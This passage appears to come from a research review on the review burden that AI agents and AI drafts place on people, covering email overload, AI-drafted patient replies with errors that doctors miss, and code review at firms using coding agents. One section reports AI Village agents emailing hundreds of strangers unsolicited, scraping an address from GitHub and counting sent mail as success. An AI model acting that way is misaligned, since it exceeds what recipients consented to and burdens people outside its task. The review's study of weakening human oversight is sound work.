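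Alert systems also work from fixed lists of rules. Each of the six rules that produced 15,060 alerts in a week has a track record, so a team can learn which ones are unreliable and rewrite them. An agent writes new commands as it works, and many will have no track record. Security teams already face a milder version of this problem, since over half of the 596 alerts that *SherAgent* sampled had never occurred before. Analysts cannot rely on memory to judge those alerts, and a reviewer of varied agent actions could rely on it even less.

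Unlike an alert, an agent can also give a fluent explanation of why its action is necessary, and the explanation may be wrong. Patent examiners are the closest match to people who review agents' work, because they read a document written by someone who wants a particular answer. They also have to find a reason to say no, just as a code reviewer does when an agent's pull request looks finished and passes its tests. If having less time affects code reviewers as it affected examiners, the reviewers will approve more changes and raise fewer objections, even when the changes are no better.

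## Email and message volume

People who receive too much email can leave some of it unanswered. They can neglect pull requests, tickets and emails from agents in the same way, but an approval prompt is harder to ignore because the agent waits for an answer. Email providers have records of billions of choices about whether to reply, which show what people do as they receive more messages.

### What people do as mail increases

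*Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) analysed 16 billion emails sent or received by 2 million Yahoo Mail users over several months. All the users had agreed to take part in such research. Each had sent at least five replies to another user and received at least five back, a condition meant to exclude automated accounts. Software measured the timing and length of replies, and no person read them.

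When users received more email in a day, they wrote more replies but answered a smaller share of their messages. That share fell from about 25 per cent when little email arrived to less than 5 per cent at around 100 messages a day. Users also replied faster and wrote shorter replies.

Reply times cover only the messages that people answered, which could explain why replies got faster under a heavier load when the queueing models predict longer waits. Suppose someone receives 20 messages and answers the 5 most important within two hours. The next day 100 arrive, and the person answers 5 that have just come in, each within ten minutes. The average reply time drops sharply, but the number of unanswered messages rises from 15 to 95. A company that judges reviewers by response time could be misled in the same way if the reviewers abandon old pull requests and take the newest ones.

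Kooti and colleagues give a similar explanation. They cite Dabbish and Kraut, who found that people felt less overloaded by email if they checked it often. People who check often are more likely to answer recent messages. Frequent checking also interrupts other work, so it may help people keep up with their email but make it harder to do tasks that need longer attention.

The low reply rate does not prove that people were overwhelmed. Five replies a day is not much writing, and many of the other 95 messages may have been advertisements or notices that needed no answer. Better evidence of overload is that the share answered still fell as volume rose when the researchers counted only mail from people the user had corresponded with, though friends and colleagues also send messages that need no reply.

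The shorter replies are harder to interpret, because a short answer can be a good one. The median reply from a phone was 20 words long, compared with 60 from a desktop computer. People with a lot of mail may have answered more of it from their phones, which would explain some of the shortening.

As their email increased, teenagers kept answering a steady share of it but wrote shorter replies. Older users changed the length of their replies less and answered a smaller share. A reviewer who responds to more work by shortening every check will appear to be keeping up, while one who skips items will leave a visible backlog.

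### Whether AI reduces the time spent on email

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested whether an AI tool makes email quicker to deal with. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers and gave a random half of them access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. Copilot could summarise email threads, flag emails that needed a response and draft replies. The researchers used records from the software to track the workers for six months.

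Workers had been spending an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, even though many of them seldom used it. Dillon and colleagues estimate that it saved 3.6 hours, or 31 per cent, for those who used it in more than half the weeks. They attribute the whole saving to these regular users, so the estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time.

Workers with Copilot still replied to about 14 email conversations a week and took about as long to answer as other workers did. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found no evidence that the time savings led people to ignore work. But the researchers could not see the content of any message, so they do not know whether people read their mail as carefully as before. Someone who reads a summary instead of the full exchange may miss something.

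The researchers' measure of time may also exaggerate the saving. They counted gaps of up to 15 minutes between opening one email and the next as time spent on email, so a worker who dealt with the same mail in fewer blocks would appear to spend fewer hours on it. Regular Copilot users did group their email this way. Microsoft sells Copilot and employs three of the four researchers, although random assignment limits how much this could have affected the result.

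ActivTrak, which sells software for tracking how employees use their computers, reports the opposite. Its *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) compares the working time of 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI tools, and finds that time rose in every category measured.

| | Dillon and colleagues | ActivTrak |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,137 workers at 66 large firms | 10,584 people whose computer use the company tracked |
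| Who used AI | A random half received Copilot | People who had adopted AI tools |
| Comparison | Workers at the same firm without Copilot | The same people before they adopted AI |
| Time on email | Down 1.3 hours a week (11%) | Up 104% |
| Other results | No detectable change in conversations answered | Chat and messaging up 145% |

The increases ActivTrak reports are hard to reconcile with its other figures. *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees* (Burleigh, 2026) gives the smallest increase in any category as 27 per cent. If the categories cover most of the working day, an increase of that size would lengthen a day of 8 hours 53 minutes to more than 11 hours. But the average workday for all employees ActivTrak tracks, 80 per cent of whom now use AI, fell by nine minutes between 2023 and 2025.

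The 10,584 people may therefore have been unusual, or something else may have changed around the time they started using AI, such as a move to a busier job or a new project that required more computer work. ActivTrak mentions no comparison group that could rule this out. It also gives the changes as percentages without the hours, and a doubling from 10 minutes a day matters much less than one from two hours.

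The Copilot experiment assigned the tool at random, so it is much better evidence of what a drafting tool does for the person who has it than of what happens when everyone has one. The typical worker in the experiment had only one close colleague with Copilot, so the tool could hardly have increased the mail they received. If most people can write emails with less effort, they may send more. A regular Copilot user spends 8.1 hours on the mail that used to take 11.7, so a 44 per cent increase in mail would cancel out the time saved.

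Dillon and colleagues found no clear differences in teams where more people had Copilot, but even in those teams only 37 per cent of close colleagues had it on average. ActivTrak's figures come from a period when AI use was far more common, so they could reflect extra mail that colleagues wrote with AI. ActivTrak measured time, not the number of messages, so its figures cannot show whether this happened.

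Neither study isolates the effect of agents that send messages on their own. Copilot helped people with their own email, and ActivTrak counted the use of AI tools in general, including the ChatGPT website. If an agent writes to people its owner would never have contacted, their replies add to the owner's work, even if the owner can answer them quickly.

### AI-drafted replies to patients

Doctors' inboxes are a more direct example of people having to check messages that an AI has written. Patients can write to their doctors through an online portal. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which clinicians spent 50 minutes a day on their inboxes, 37 per cent of it outside working hours. Some hospitals now use AI to draft a reply to each message. The clinician can edit the draft or write a new reply, and is responsible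 for whatever is sent.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised study of such drafts at UC San Diego Health in 2023. Of the 52 physicians who volunteered, 25 received drafts immediately and 27 received them three weeks later. Another 70 who had not volunteered served as a second comparison group.

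Across 10,679 replies, drafts caused physicians to spend about 22 per cent more time reading before they began a reply. Their replies were 18 per cent longer. Writing time fell by about 6 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Before they had drafts, physicians in the group that received them first spent a median of 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds writing. At those speeds, the drafts would add about 6 seconds of reading and save perhaps 4 seconds of writing.

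The reading time included any time spent looking at the draft before clicking to reply. Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce one draft of 103 words, and six seconds is hardly enough to read it. Physicians may have skimmed most drafts, ignored many, or finished reading after they clicked.

The 103-word draft shows why a doctor may need to change a fluent reply. It told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept only the opening sentence, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless the patient had fallen or hit the elbow, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first. By default, the software also added a line saying that the doctor had reviewed and edited the message, but a patient or auditor cannot tell from that line how careful the review was.

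Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians started from an AI draft in 58 per cent of their 919 replies, but often deleted nearly all of it.

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Time before starting | Time writing | Total time | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 390 | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds | 34 |
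| Started from the draft and kept 10% or more | 227 | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds | 54 |
| Started from the draft and kept less than 10% | 302 | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds | 37 |

The times are medians, so the two stages do not add up to the total. Clinicians who kept a useful amount of the draft took longer to begin but wrote faster, and finished in about the same time as those who started from a blank page. They also sent longer messages, which may be more helpful to patients but take longer to read. In a third of all replies, the clinician started from the draft and then discarded nearly all of it. The clinicians chose when to use a draft and probably used it for easier questions, so the comparison may make drafts look better than they are.

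In a much larger study at NYU Langone Health, clinicians used a smaller share of the drafts. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports on more than 55,000 patient messages over ten months. Clinicians started from 19.4 per cent of the drafts they were shown, and took a median of 331 seconds to respond with a draft and 355 seconds without one. Saving 24 seconds on a fifth of messages averages less than 5 seconds per message. If clinicians spent 6 seconds looking at each draft they rejected, they would lose the whole saving.

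Drafts can still make the job feel easier. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports on a pilot with 162 clinicians at Stanford. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the clinicians used about 20 per cent of the drafts, and the time they spent reading and writing did not change. But they reported a significantly lower task load and less exhaustion from work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes a similar pattern across pilots in real clinics: time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt less burdened. Starting from a draft may take less effort than starting from a blank page, even when it takes just as long.

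These studies took place in 2023 and 2024, and AI models have improved a great deal since then. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate draft replies to 51 messages from cancer patients, without telling them which system wrote each draft. Drafts from the records company Epic averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Two newer systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the newer drafts to need much less editing, but the study did not measure editing time.

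Other recent work is less encouraging. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors and compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply, an estimate based on the drafts' content rather than on timing doctors at work. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) reports that models write better drafts when their instructions list the themes a clinician's reply should cover, which may let hospitals avoid some of the editing.

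### Errors that doctors leave in

A reply that takes the same time to write can still be worse if the doctor misses a mistake in the AI draft. Biro and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to test how often this happens. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites answered 18 patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians missed about two thirds of these errors, some of which Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes as serious.

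The exact rate is uncertain because it is based on 20 physicians and only four faulty drafts. The physicians also knew that no patient would receive their replies, which may have made them less careful. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, probably a higher share than in ordinary work, and research on the prevalence effect suggests that physicians would miss an even larger share of errors if errors were rarer.

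The simulation shows that a hospital cannot assume AI drafts are safe merely because a doctor has to press "send". It does not show that the drafts make replies worse overall. Doctors also make mistakes when they write their own replies, and a fair test would count the errors in both kinds of reply.

Hu and colleagues describe a study in which researchers wrote 100 messages from imaginary cancer patients and had the AI model GPT-4 draft replies. About 7 per cent of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If doctors used drafts like these for every reply and missed two thirds of the dangerous errors, nearly 5 in every 100 replies sent to patients would be dangerous.

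In practice the number would be much lower, partly because clinicians at Stanford and NYU ignored about four in five drafts. Low use makes the software look unsuccessful, but it also provides some protection against errors in the drafts, because a doctor who writes a reply from scratch is less likely to repeat them. Better drafts will probably weaken this protection, since doctors will use more of them.

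Whether patients become safer then depends on how much better the drafts are. The next table is based on the assumptions that doctors use good and bad drafts equally often and always miss two thirds of dangerous errors. Both are simplifications, since doctors probably reject the worst drafts more often.

| Drafts with a dangerous error | Drafts that doctors use | Dangerous replies per 1,000 messages |
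|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 9 |
| 2% | 90% | 12 |
| 1% | 90% | 6 |

In the middle row, the drafts contain less than a third as many dangerous errors as before, but more dangerous replies reach patients because doctors rely on the drafts much more often.

### Agents that write to strangers

The thank-you email to Rob Pike was one of many that the AI Village agents sent in December 2025. The agents took "random acts of kindness" to mean sending "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers", according to the project's own summary, quoted in *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, an article on the open-source news site It's FOSS. After the programmers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum complained, the agents began working on rules for asking people's consent and a prototype opt-in site.

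The log that Willison published shows that the agent met few obstacles in emailing Rob Pike. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then used the ordinary Gmail website. One session ended after the agent had typed the subject but not the message, so it opened another to finish. Its instructions to itself included confirming that the email had gone out by checking that the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59, which could not show whether Pike wanted the email.

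Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, received a similar email signed by Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. He responded with *Thanks AI!*, a sarcastic public letter thanking AI companies. Gizmodo reports that Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, acknowledged Pike's "strong negative experience" but defended the value of observing how agents pursue open-ended goals.

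A count of email replies would leave out much of the work that these emails caused, because it took place outside the agents' inboxes. Hickey wrote a public letter, Willison traced Pike's email, and Binksmith had to answer the criticism.

These cases do not show how many human replies an agent's email typically produces. The 6 per cent reply rate in the earlier example of an agent that sends 500 emails a day was an assumption. Kooti and colleagues studied mail from long before such agents existed, and Dillon and colleagues studied a tool that helped people with their own mail, so neither study gives a reply rate for email sent by agents.

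Researchers could measure the work that agents' emails create for people by recording every email a group of agents sent and following the recipients for several weeks. They would need to count replies, complaints and requests to stop, and ask a random sample of recipients how long they had spent on the message. If people sent similar emails to a comparable group, the researchers could also see whether recipients treat an agent's mail differently.

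Any measured reply rate would probably change as agents sent more mail. If recipients react as the Yahoo users did, they will answer a smaller share of the emails they receive. An agent's owner might then see fewer replies per email and conclude that the agent was causing less work, even though recipients were spending more time sorting their mail and leaving more messages from other people unanswered.

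## Code review in companies and projects that use coding agents

Code review leaves a fuller record than most other work that agents create for people. GitHub and similar services store the time of every submission, comment, approval and merge, along with the account responsible. Researchers have used these records to follow developers from before they had AI tools until AI was writing most of their code.

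Many of these studies compare each developer or firm before and after adopting AI, so lasting differences between developers or firms cancel out. They also subtract the change over the same months among those whose use of AI stayed the same, which removes the effects of anything common to all of them, such as a holiday.

The comparison can mislead if something else changes when a developer starts using AI. For example, a developer who first tries an agent in the month a large project begins will appear to gain more from the agent than they did.

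### How much more there is to review

The most detailed record comes from one mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

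The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of active developers also grew, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which left each with about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code to read increased more than the number of pull requests did.

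AI may not have caused all of this growth. From a before-and-after comparison, He and colleagues estimate that AI had raised the output of the developers who used it by about 46 per cent at April 2026 levels of use. The rest of the growth follows a company-wide trend that their method cannot attribute to any one cause. They are more certain that AI raised output than of how much, because their estimates of the average effect of adopting it range from 14 to 42 per cent depending on the statistical method. They looked for signs that developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target and found none. The cause made little difference to reviewers, because somebody had to deal with each pull request or let it through.

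*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports similar pressure on reviewers at a much larger company. Over a year, the number of code changes per developer rose by 51 per cent, and Meta attributes more than 80 per cent of that increase to agents. The number of lines per change merged by people also rose, by 105.9 per cent. Together, these increases imply about three times as many lines per developer, if both figures cover the same changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review. Adams and colleagues work at Meta and give these trends as the reason for building software that approves low-risk changes without a person, so they had an interest in showing that human reviewers could not keep up.

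Neither company is typical. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) covers hundreds of firms, using data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. Its estimates have changed as Chen and Stratton revised the paper with more data. The November figures below come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), a blog post about the 14 November version. A German podcast episode, Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), gives the same sample of 720,542 developers at 655 firms.

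| Effect of adopting AI agents | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56.1% |
| Comments on each pull request | More | +38.6% |

A finished task here is an item on a team's work list that the team closed after putting the code into use. The August version ruled out a rise of more than 12 per cent in finished tasks, but the November estimate is slightly higher than that. The difference may come from the five extra months of data, which include newer agents.

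These effects are much smaller than the growth at the company with the target, partly because Chen and Stratton give each firm a single adoption date. Their estimate therefore averages over developers who use the agent heavily and developers who hardly use it.

According to Woodruff, the November version also estimates that people spent 43.4 per cent more labour on review and 22.7 per cent less on coding. This is better evidence of induced load than a count of pull requests, but it does not mean that developers worked more overall. With these percentages, someone who used to spend 25 hours a week coding and 5 reviewing would spend about 19 coding and 7 reviewing, reducing the total from 30 hours to about 26.

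### Where the extra code stops

Developers who use agents write much more code, but much less of the increase reaches the software's users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced this through successive stages of software production, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers from the same year who appeared not to use AI were using it privately.

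The next table shows output after developers adopted all three generations of tools: software that completes code as they type, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

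Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to later stages, such as reviewing pull requests and launching products, where people still do some of the work and AI output cannot easily replace their effort.

They express this as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. The elasticity measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, so extra ones are useless on their own, like bicycle wheels without frames. At a very high value, either input can replace the other. At 0.25, extra AI output helps a little at first, then hardly at all.

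A simplified case with one stage shows how quickly the gains from more AI output shrink when human effort stays the same. Suppose the AI's output X and human effort H matter equally and start at the same level. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, final output is (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling X raises final output by 21 per cent. Multiplying X by ten raises it by 26 per cent, and even an unlimited supply of AI-written code would add almost nothing more.

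Code review may not be the bottleneck behind the 0.25 figure. Many public projects have a single developer and no reviewer. Teams may also release on a fixed schedule and put more into each release, and some of the extra code may not be worth releasing. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no rise in how much people used them in their first three months.

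Chen and Stratton have better evidence about review itself, because they observe pull requests waiting longer. They also simulate the next five years, and Woodruff reports that software output in the simulation rises by 57.8 per cent by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4 per cent if review speeds up as fast as coding. A five-year forecast depends heavily on its assumptions, but it gives managers who believe it a strong reason to make review faster. Woodruff worries that approving more changes automatically would reduce the time to approval just as much as helping people understand changes sooner would.

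### Whether people check less

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 per cent to 68. The share that people reviewed with a written comment fell from about 39 per cent to 21, while the share they approved without comment stayed near half. The share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19 per cent to 84.

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the table converts the percentages into counts, starting from 100. The counts are approximate, since the percentages and the growth in volume may not cover exactly the same months.

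| What people did with each pull request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it silently | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but nine times as many pull requests went through with no human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a limited amount of careful attention to give, much as the queueing models in which reviewers skip and shorten checks would predict.

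Reviewers may have chosen fairly sensibly where to focus that attention. The average number of human comments per pull request rose after the target, even though a smaller share of pull requests had a commented review, so people may have written more about fewer changes. A reviewer can also approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong, and has less to add when an AI reviewer has already listed the faults. The records do not show which silent approvals came from reviewers who had read the change.

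He et al. have a comparison group for their estimates of developers' output but not for these company-wide trends in review, so they describe the trends without claiming that AI caused all of them. Some of the shift resulted from the company's decision, late in the period, to start sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, people wrote more comments on each pull request, and the time a pull request spent under active review rose by 58.5 per cent. Although 79.1 per cent of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. Woodruff had written that most teams approve code with little scrutiny when output rises, but withdrew the claim after reading the November version of their paper.

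The labour estimates suggest that the firms' review effort roughly kept pace with the growth in code. Review labour rose by 43.4 per cent and lines of code by 44 per cent, so people spent about as much effort on each line as before. They spent about 6 per cent more on each pull request.

The most likely reason for the difference is the size of the increase. A firm that receives a third more pull requests can move some people from coding to reviewing, but one that receives three times as many would have to move far more, and they would need to know the code. Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code did 82.8 per cent of the reviews, so a new recruit could not quickly take over much of the work. The firms may also be unusually careful, since they pay for software to monitor their engineering teams.

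Reviewers in public projects show some of both patterns. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI-written pull requests, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end of that period, 17 per cent of pull requests showed signs of AI use, and the true share was probably higher.

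| Merged pull requests | Share that another person reviewed |
|---|---|
| All, early 2024 | About 80% |
| Without traces of AI, October 2025 to June 2026 | About 80% |
| With traces of AI, October 2025 to June 2026 | Typically 8.1 percentage points lower |
| From very high-volume accounts, early 2024 | About 50% |
| From very high-volume accounts, October 2025 to June 2026 | Fell below 30% |

The 42 high-volume accounts each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. Bodkin and colleagues treat them as operators of automated "fleets", but the definition depends only on volume, so it includes automation that has nothing to do with AI agents. Part of the fall in human review came from changes in which projects were active. In projects active throughout, people still reviewed about 40 per cent of these accounts' pull requests.

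The 8.1-point gap between AI and other pull requests disappears when each contributor, rather than each pull request, counts equally. In a hypothetical project, one person submits 200 AI-written pull requests, and colleagues review 60 per cent of them. Nine others submit 10 each, and colleagues review 85 per cent of those. People reviewed 68 per cent of all the pull requests, but the average contributor had 82.5 per cent reviewed. In the real data, a few prolific contributors seem to account for the gap. They may be trusted maintainers whose colleagues rarely checked their work even before they used AI.

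The number of comments per thousand lines of code that people reviewed fell to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI, and to 46 per cent for other changes. But the typical regular contributor was submitting 183 per cent more code, so people may have been writing as many comments as before and spreading them over far more code. Some of the decline for changes without traces may come from AI-written code that Bodkin and colleagues could not detect.

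A human comment on a pull request does not always mean that someone has independently reviewed the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written pull requests receive no review. When people did take part, they were often steering the agent that wrote the code.

These figures all describe groups whose members change over time, but *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows the same 400 people as they gain experience reviewing agents' code. They came to approve a larger share of pull requests and ask for changes less often. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would better agents. The study therefore looks separately at 108 people who had reviewed code from more than one agent. If one agent had improved, their approval of its code should have risen more than their approval of other agents' code. This test cannot rule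 out that all the agents improved together, which is quite likely when AI models in general are getting better.

For the same reviewers, the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That figure includes the time a pull request spends waiting, so the increase does not show that they read more carefully. A growing backlog can lengthen the wait even if reviewers spend less time reading each pull request.

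### More changes or poorer ones

Researchers disagree about why review has become slower. Agents may produce too many changes, or they may produce changes that each take more work to review. An organisation could address the first problem by limiting how much its agents submit. The second would require better agents, or developers who check the agents' work before asking a colleague to review it.

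Chen and Stratton think the quality of the drafts is part of the problem. After firms adopted agents, a larger share of their code changes needed revision and reviewers wrote more comments, both of which poorer drafts would cause. In their model of software production, AI can therefore lower the quality of code as well as increase the amount.

He et al. compared AI-labelled pull requests with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-labelled ones took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge and received about 9 per cent more human comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. He et al. argue that buggier code would have needed more rounds, and conclude that the delay occurs because the volume of work is growing while the supply of reviewers is fixed.

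Their comparison does not support that conclusion well. A backlog that slows every pull request in a given month slows the AI-labelled ones and the others alike, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between them. Reviewers may leave AI-written changes until last, or may find them harder to understand. If the changes are harder to understand, then quality, as a reviewer would judge it, is at least partly responsible, even if the code works.

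The number of revision rounds is also a weak measure of quality. A hurried reviewer may write a few comments and approve the change anyway, and an agent can address ten objections in one round. Holding size constant also excludes any difficulty that larger changes cause reviewers, and AI-labelled pull requests were about 56 per cent larger than others. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) likewise found that reviews involving agents more often cover very large changes.

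More comments and revisions do not prove that drafts are worse. Reviewers may look harder at code they know an AI wrote, and people whom a firm has moved from coding to review may have more time to object. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed understood their agents' code only superficially, so a developer who submits such code may also take longer to answer a reviewer's questions, even when the code works.

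Most of the extra review labour in Chen and Stratton's figures seems to come from the larger number of pull requests. That number rose by 35.7 per cent, which would have raised review labour by the same percentage if each pull request had needed as much work as before. Labour rose by 43.4 per cent, so extra work on each pull request accounts for only a small part of the increase, though the estimates have margins of error and that part could be larger. Poorer drafts could still explain more of the delay than of the labour, because a pull request that goes back to its author waits for a reply.

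Studies of public projects have not settled whether AI-generated code takes more work to review. Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. If an ordinary change takes two rounds, that is about one extra round for every four changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests differed only negligibly from people's in number of comments, number of commits and time to merge. In samples this large, even tiny differences can be statistically significant.

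Security advisories, which are public notices of software weaknesses, face a similar delay. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) measured how long advisories on GitHub waited for review after publication. Among those that began as notices from the software project, advisories associated with AI waited a median of 7.4 days, compared with 6.0 days for all advisories from the same months. Among those that first appeared in a national database, the medians were 12.0 and 7.4 days. The waiting times overlapped a good deal, so many AI-associated advisories were reviewed sooner than ordinary ones. Waits also grew during 2026 for project notices in general, which fits a shortage of reviewers better than a fault specific to AI-written work.

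Both explanations are probably partly right, though the evidence about hours of work supports volume more strongly. To separate them properly, a researcher would have to give reviewers unlabeled AI-written and human-written solutions to the same tasks and keep the number of changes per reviewer fixed. Any difference in review time would then have to come from the changes themselves.

### What reverts and bug reports can show about harm

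When a merged change causes trouble, a team can undo it with another pull request, called a revert. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study period than at the beginning. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say it cannot rule out slower or less visible damage.

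Most faults never lead to a revert. Developers don't revert faults they haven't noticed, and with an agent they may find it easier to write a fix than to undo the whole change. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were repairing new AI-written code or fixing old defects, because they had no records linking each fix to the change that caused the problem.

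The revert rate can also stay nearly the same while many more serious faults get through review. In the invented example below, 1 per cent of changes contain a serious fault, and the number of changes grows as it did at the company. Reviewers used to catch half of the serious faults and now catch a quarter. Teams revert one in five of the serious faults that reviewers miss, and another 2 per cent of changes for ordinary reasons.

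| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Changes with a serious fault | 10 | 31 |
| Serious faults that get through | 5 | 23 |
| Reverts of serious faults | 1 | 5 |
| Reverts for ordinary reasons | 20 | 62 |
| Reverts as a share of all changes | 2.1% | 2.2% |

More than four times as many serious faults get through, yet the share of changes that are reverted stays almost the same. If reviewers had continued to catch half of the faults, about 15 or 16 would have got through. More than half of the increase therefore comes from the larger number of changes, and the rest comes from reviewers catching a smaller share of the faults. A company that tracks only the revert rate would miss both causes.

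Bug reports have similar limits as evidence. Jellyfish, describing an early version of Chen and Stratton's study with 500 companies, said that code quality did not seem to be suffering. Woodruff reports that the November version also found no significant change in bug reports per developer, and infers that reviewers are catching the agents' mistakes and sending them back. That would explain why so much more code leads to only slightly more finished work. But bug reports would also stay level if agents' code were no worse than people's before review, or if no one had found the faults yet. The study has no data on service failures, but one of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed said that AI-written changes had caused outages, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code.

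The records are much better evidence of whether people reviewed code than of whether harm resulted. They show directly which pull requests had no human review, and that the number of these rose ninefold at one company. How carefully people reviewed a change is harder to judge, because comments and elapsed time are only rough signs of attention. Harmful changes that reviewers missed appear in the records only if somebody later found them.

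A company could learn more by tracing defects to the changes that caused them and noting how much human and automated review each change had received. Bodkin and colleagues cite this proposal, which comes from Chan and colleagues. The results would need careful interpretation because teams tend to give risky changes more review, so the changes that people reviewed most closely might cause the most failures even if reviewing helped.

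Assigning review at random would avoid this problem. A company could take changes that it was already willing to approve automatically and still send a random half of them to a human reviewer. If one such change in 1,000 causes a failure and human review prevents half of the failures, the company would need about 47,000 changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few companies produce that many quickly, but Meta's software reviews as many as 25,000 changes a day, so Meta could collect enough in about four days and then wait to see which ones failed.

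## Surveys, interviews and case reports

Code review records show which changes nobody reviewed, but not what reviewers were thinking when they approved the rest. Surveys and interviews can reveal some of this, and a case report can describe how one backlog arose and what people did about it.

### What code reviewers say

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a large, unnamed software company. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the fourth was an intern there. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they chose for reviewing a lot of code, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. They emailed 28,130 people in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses (9 per cent).

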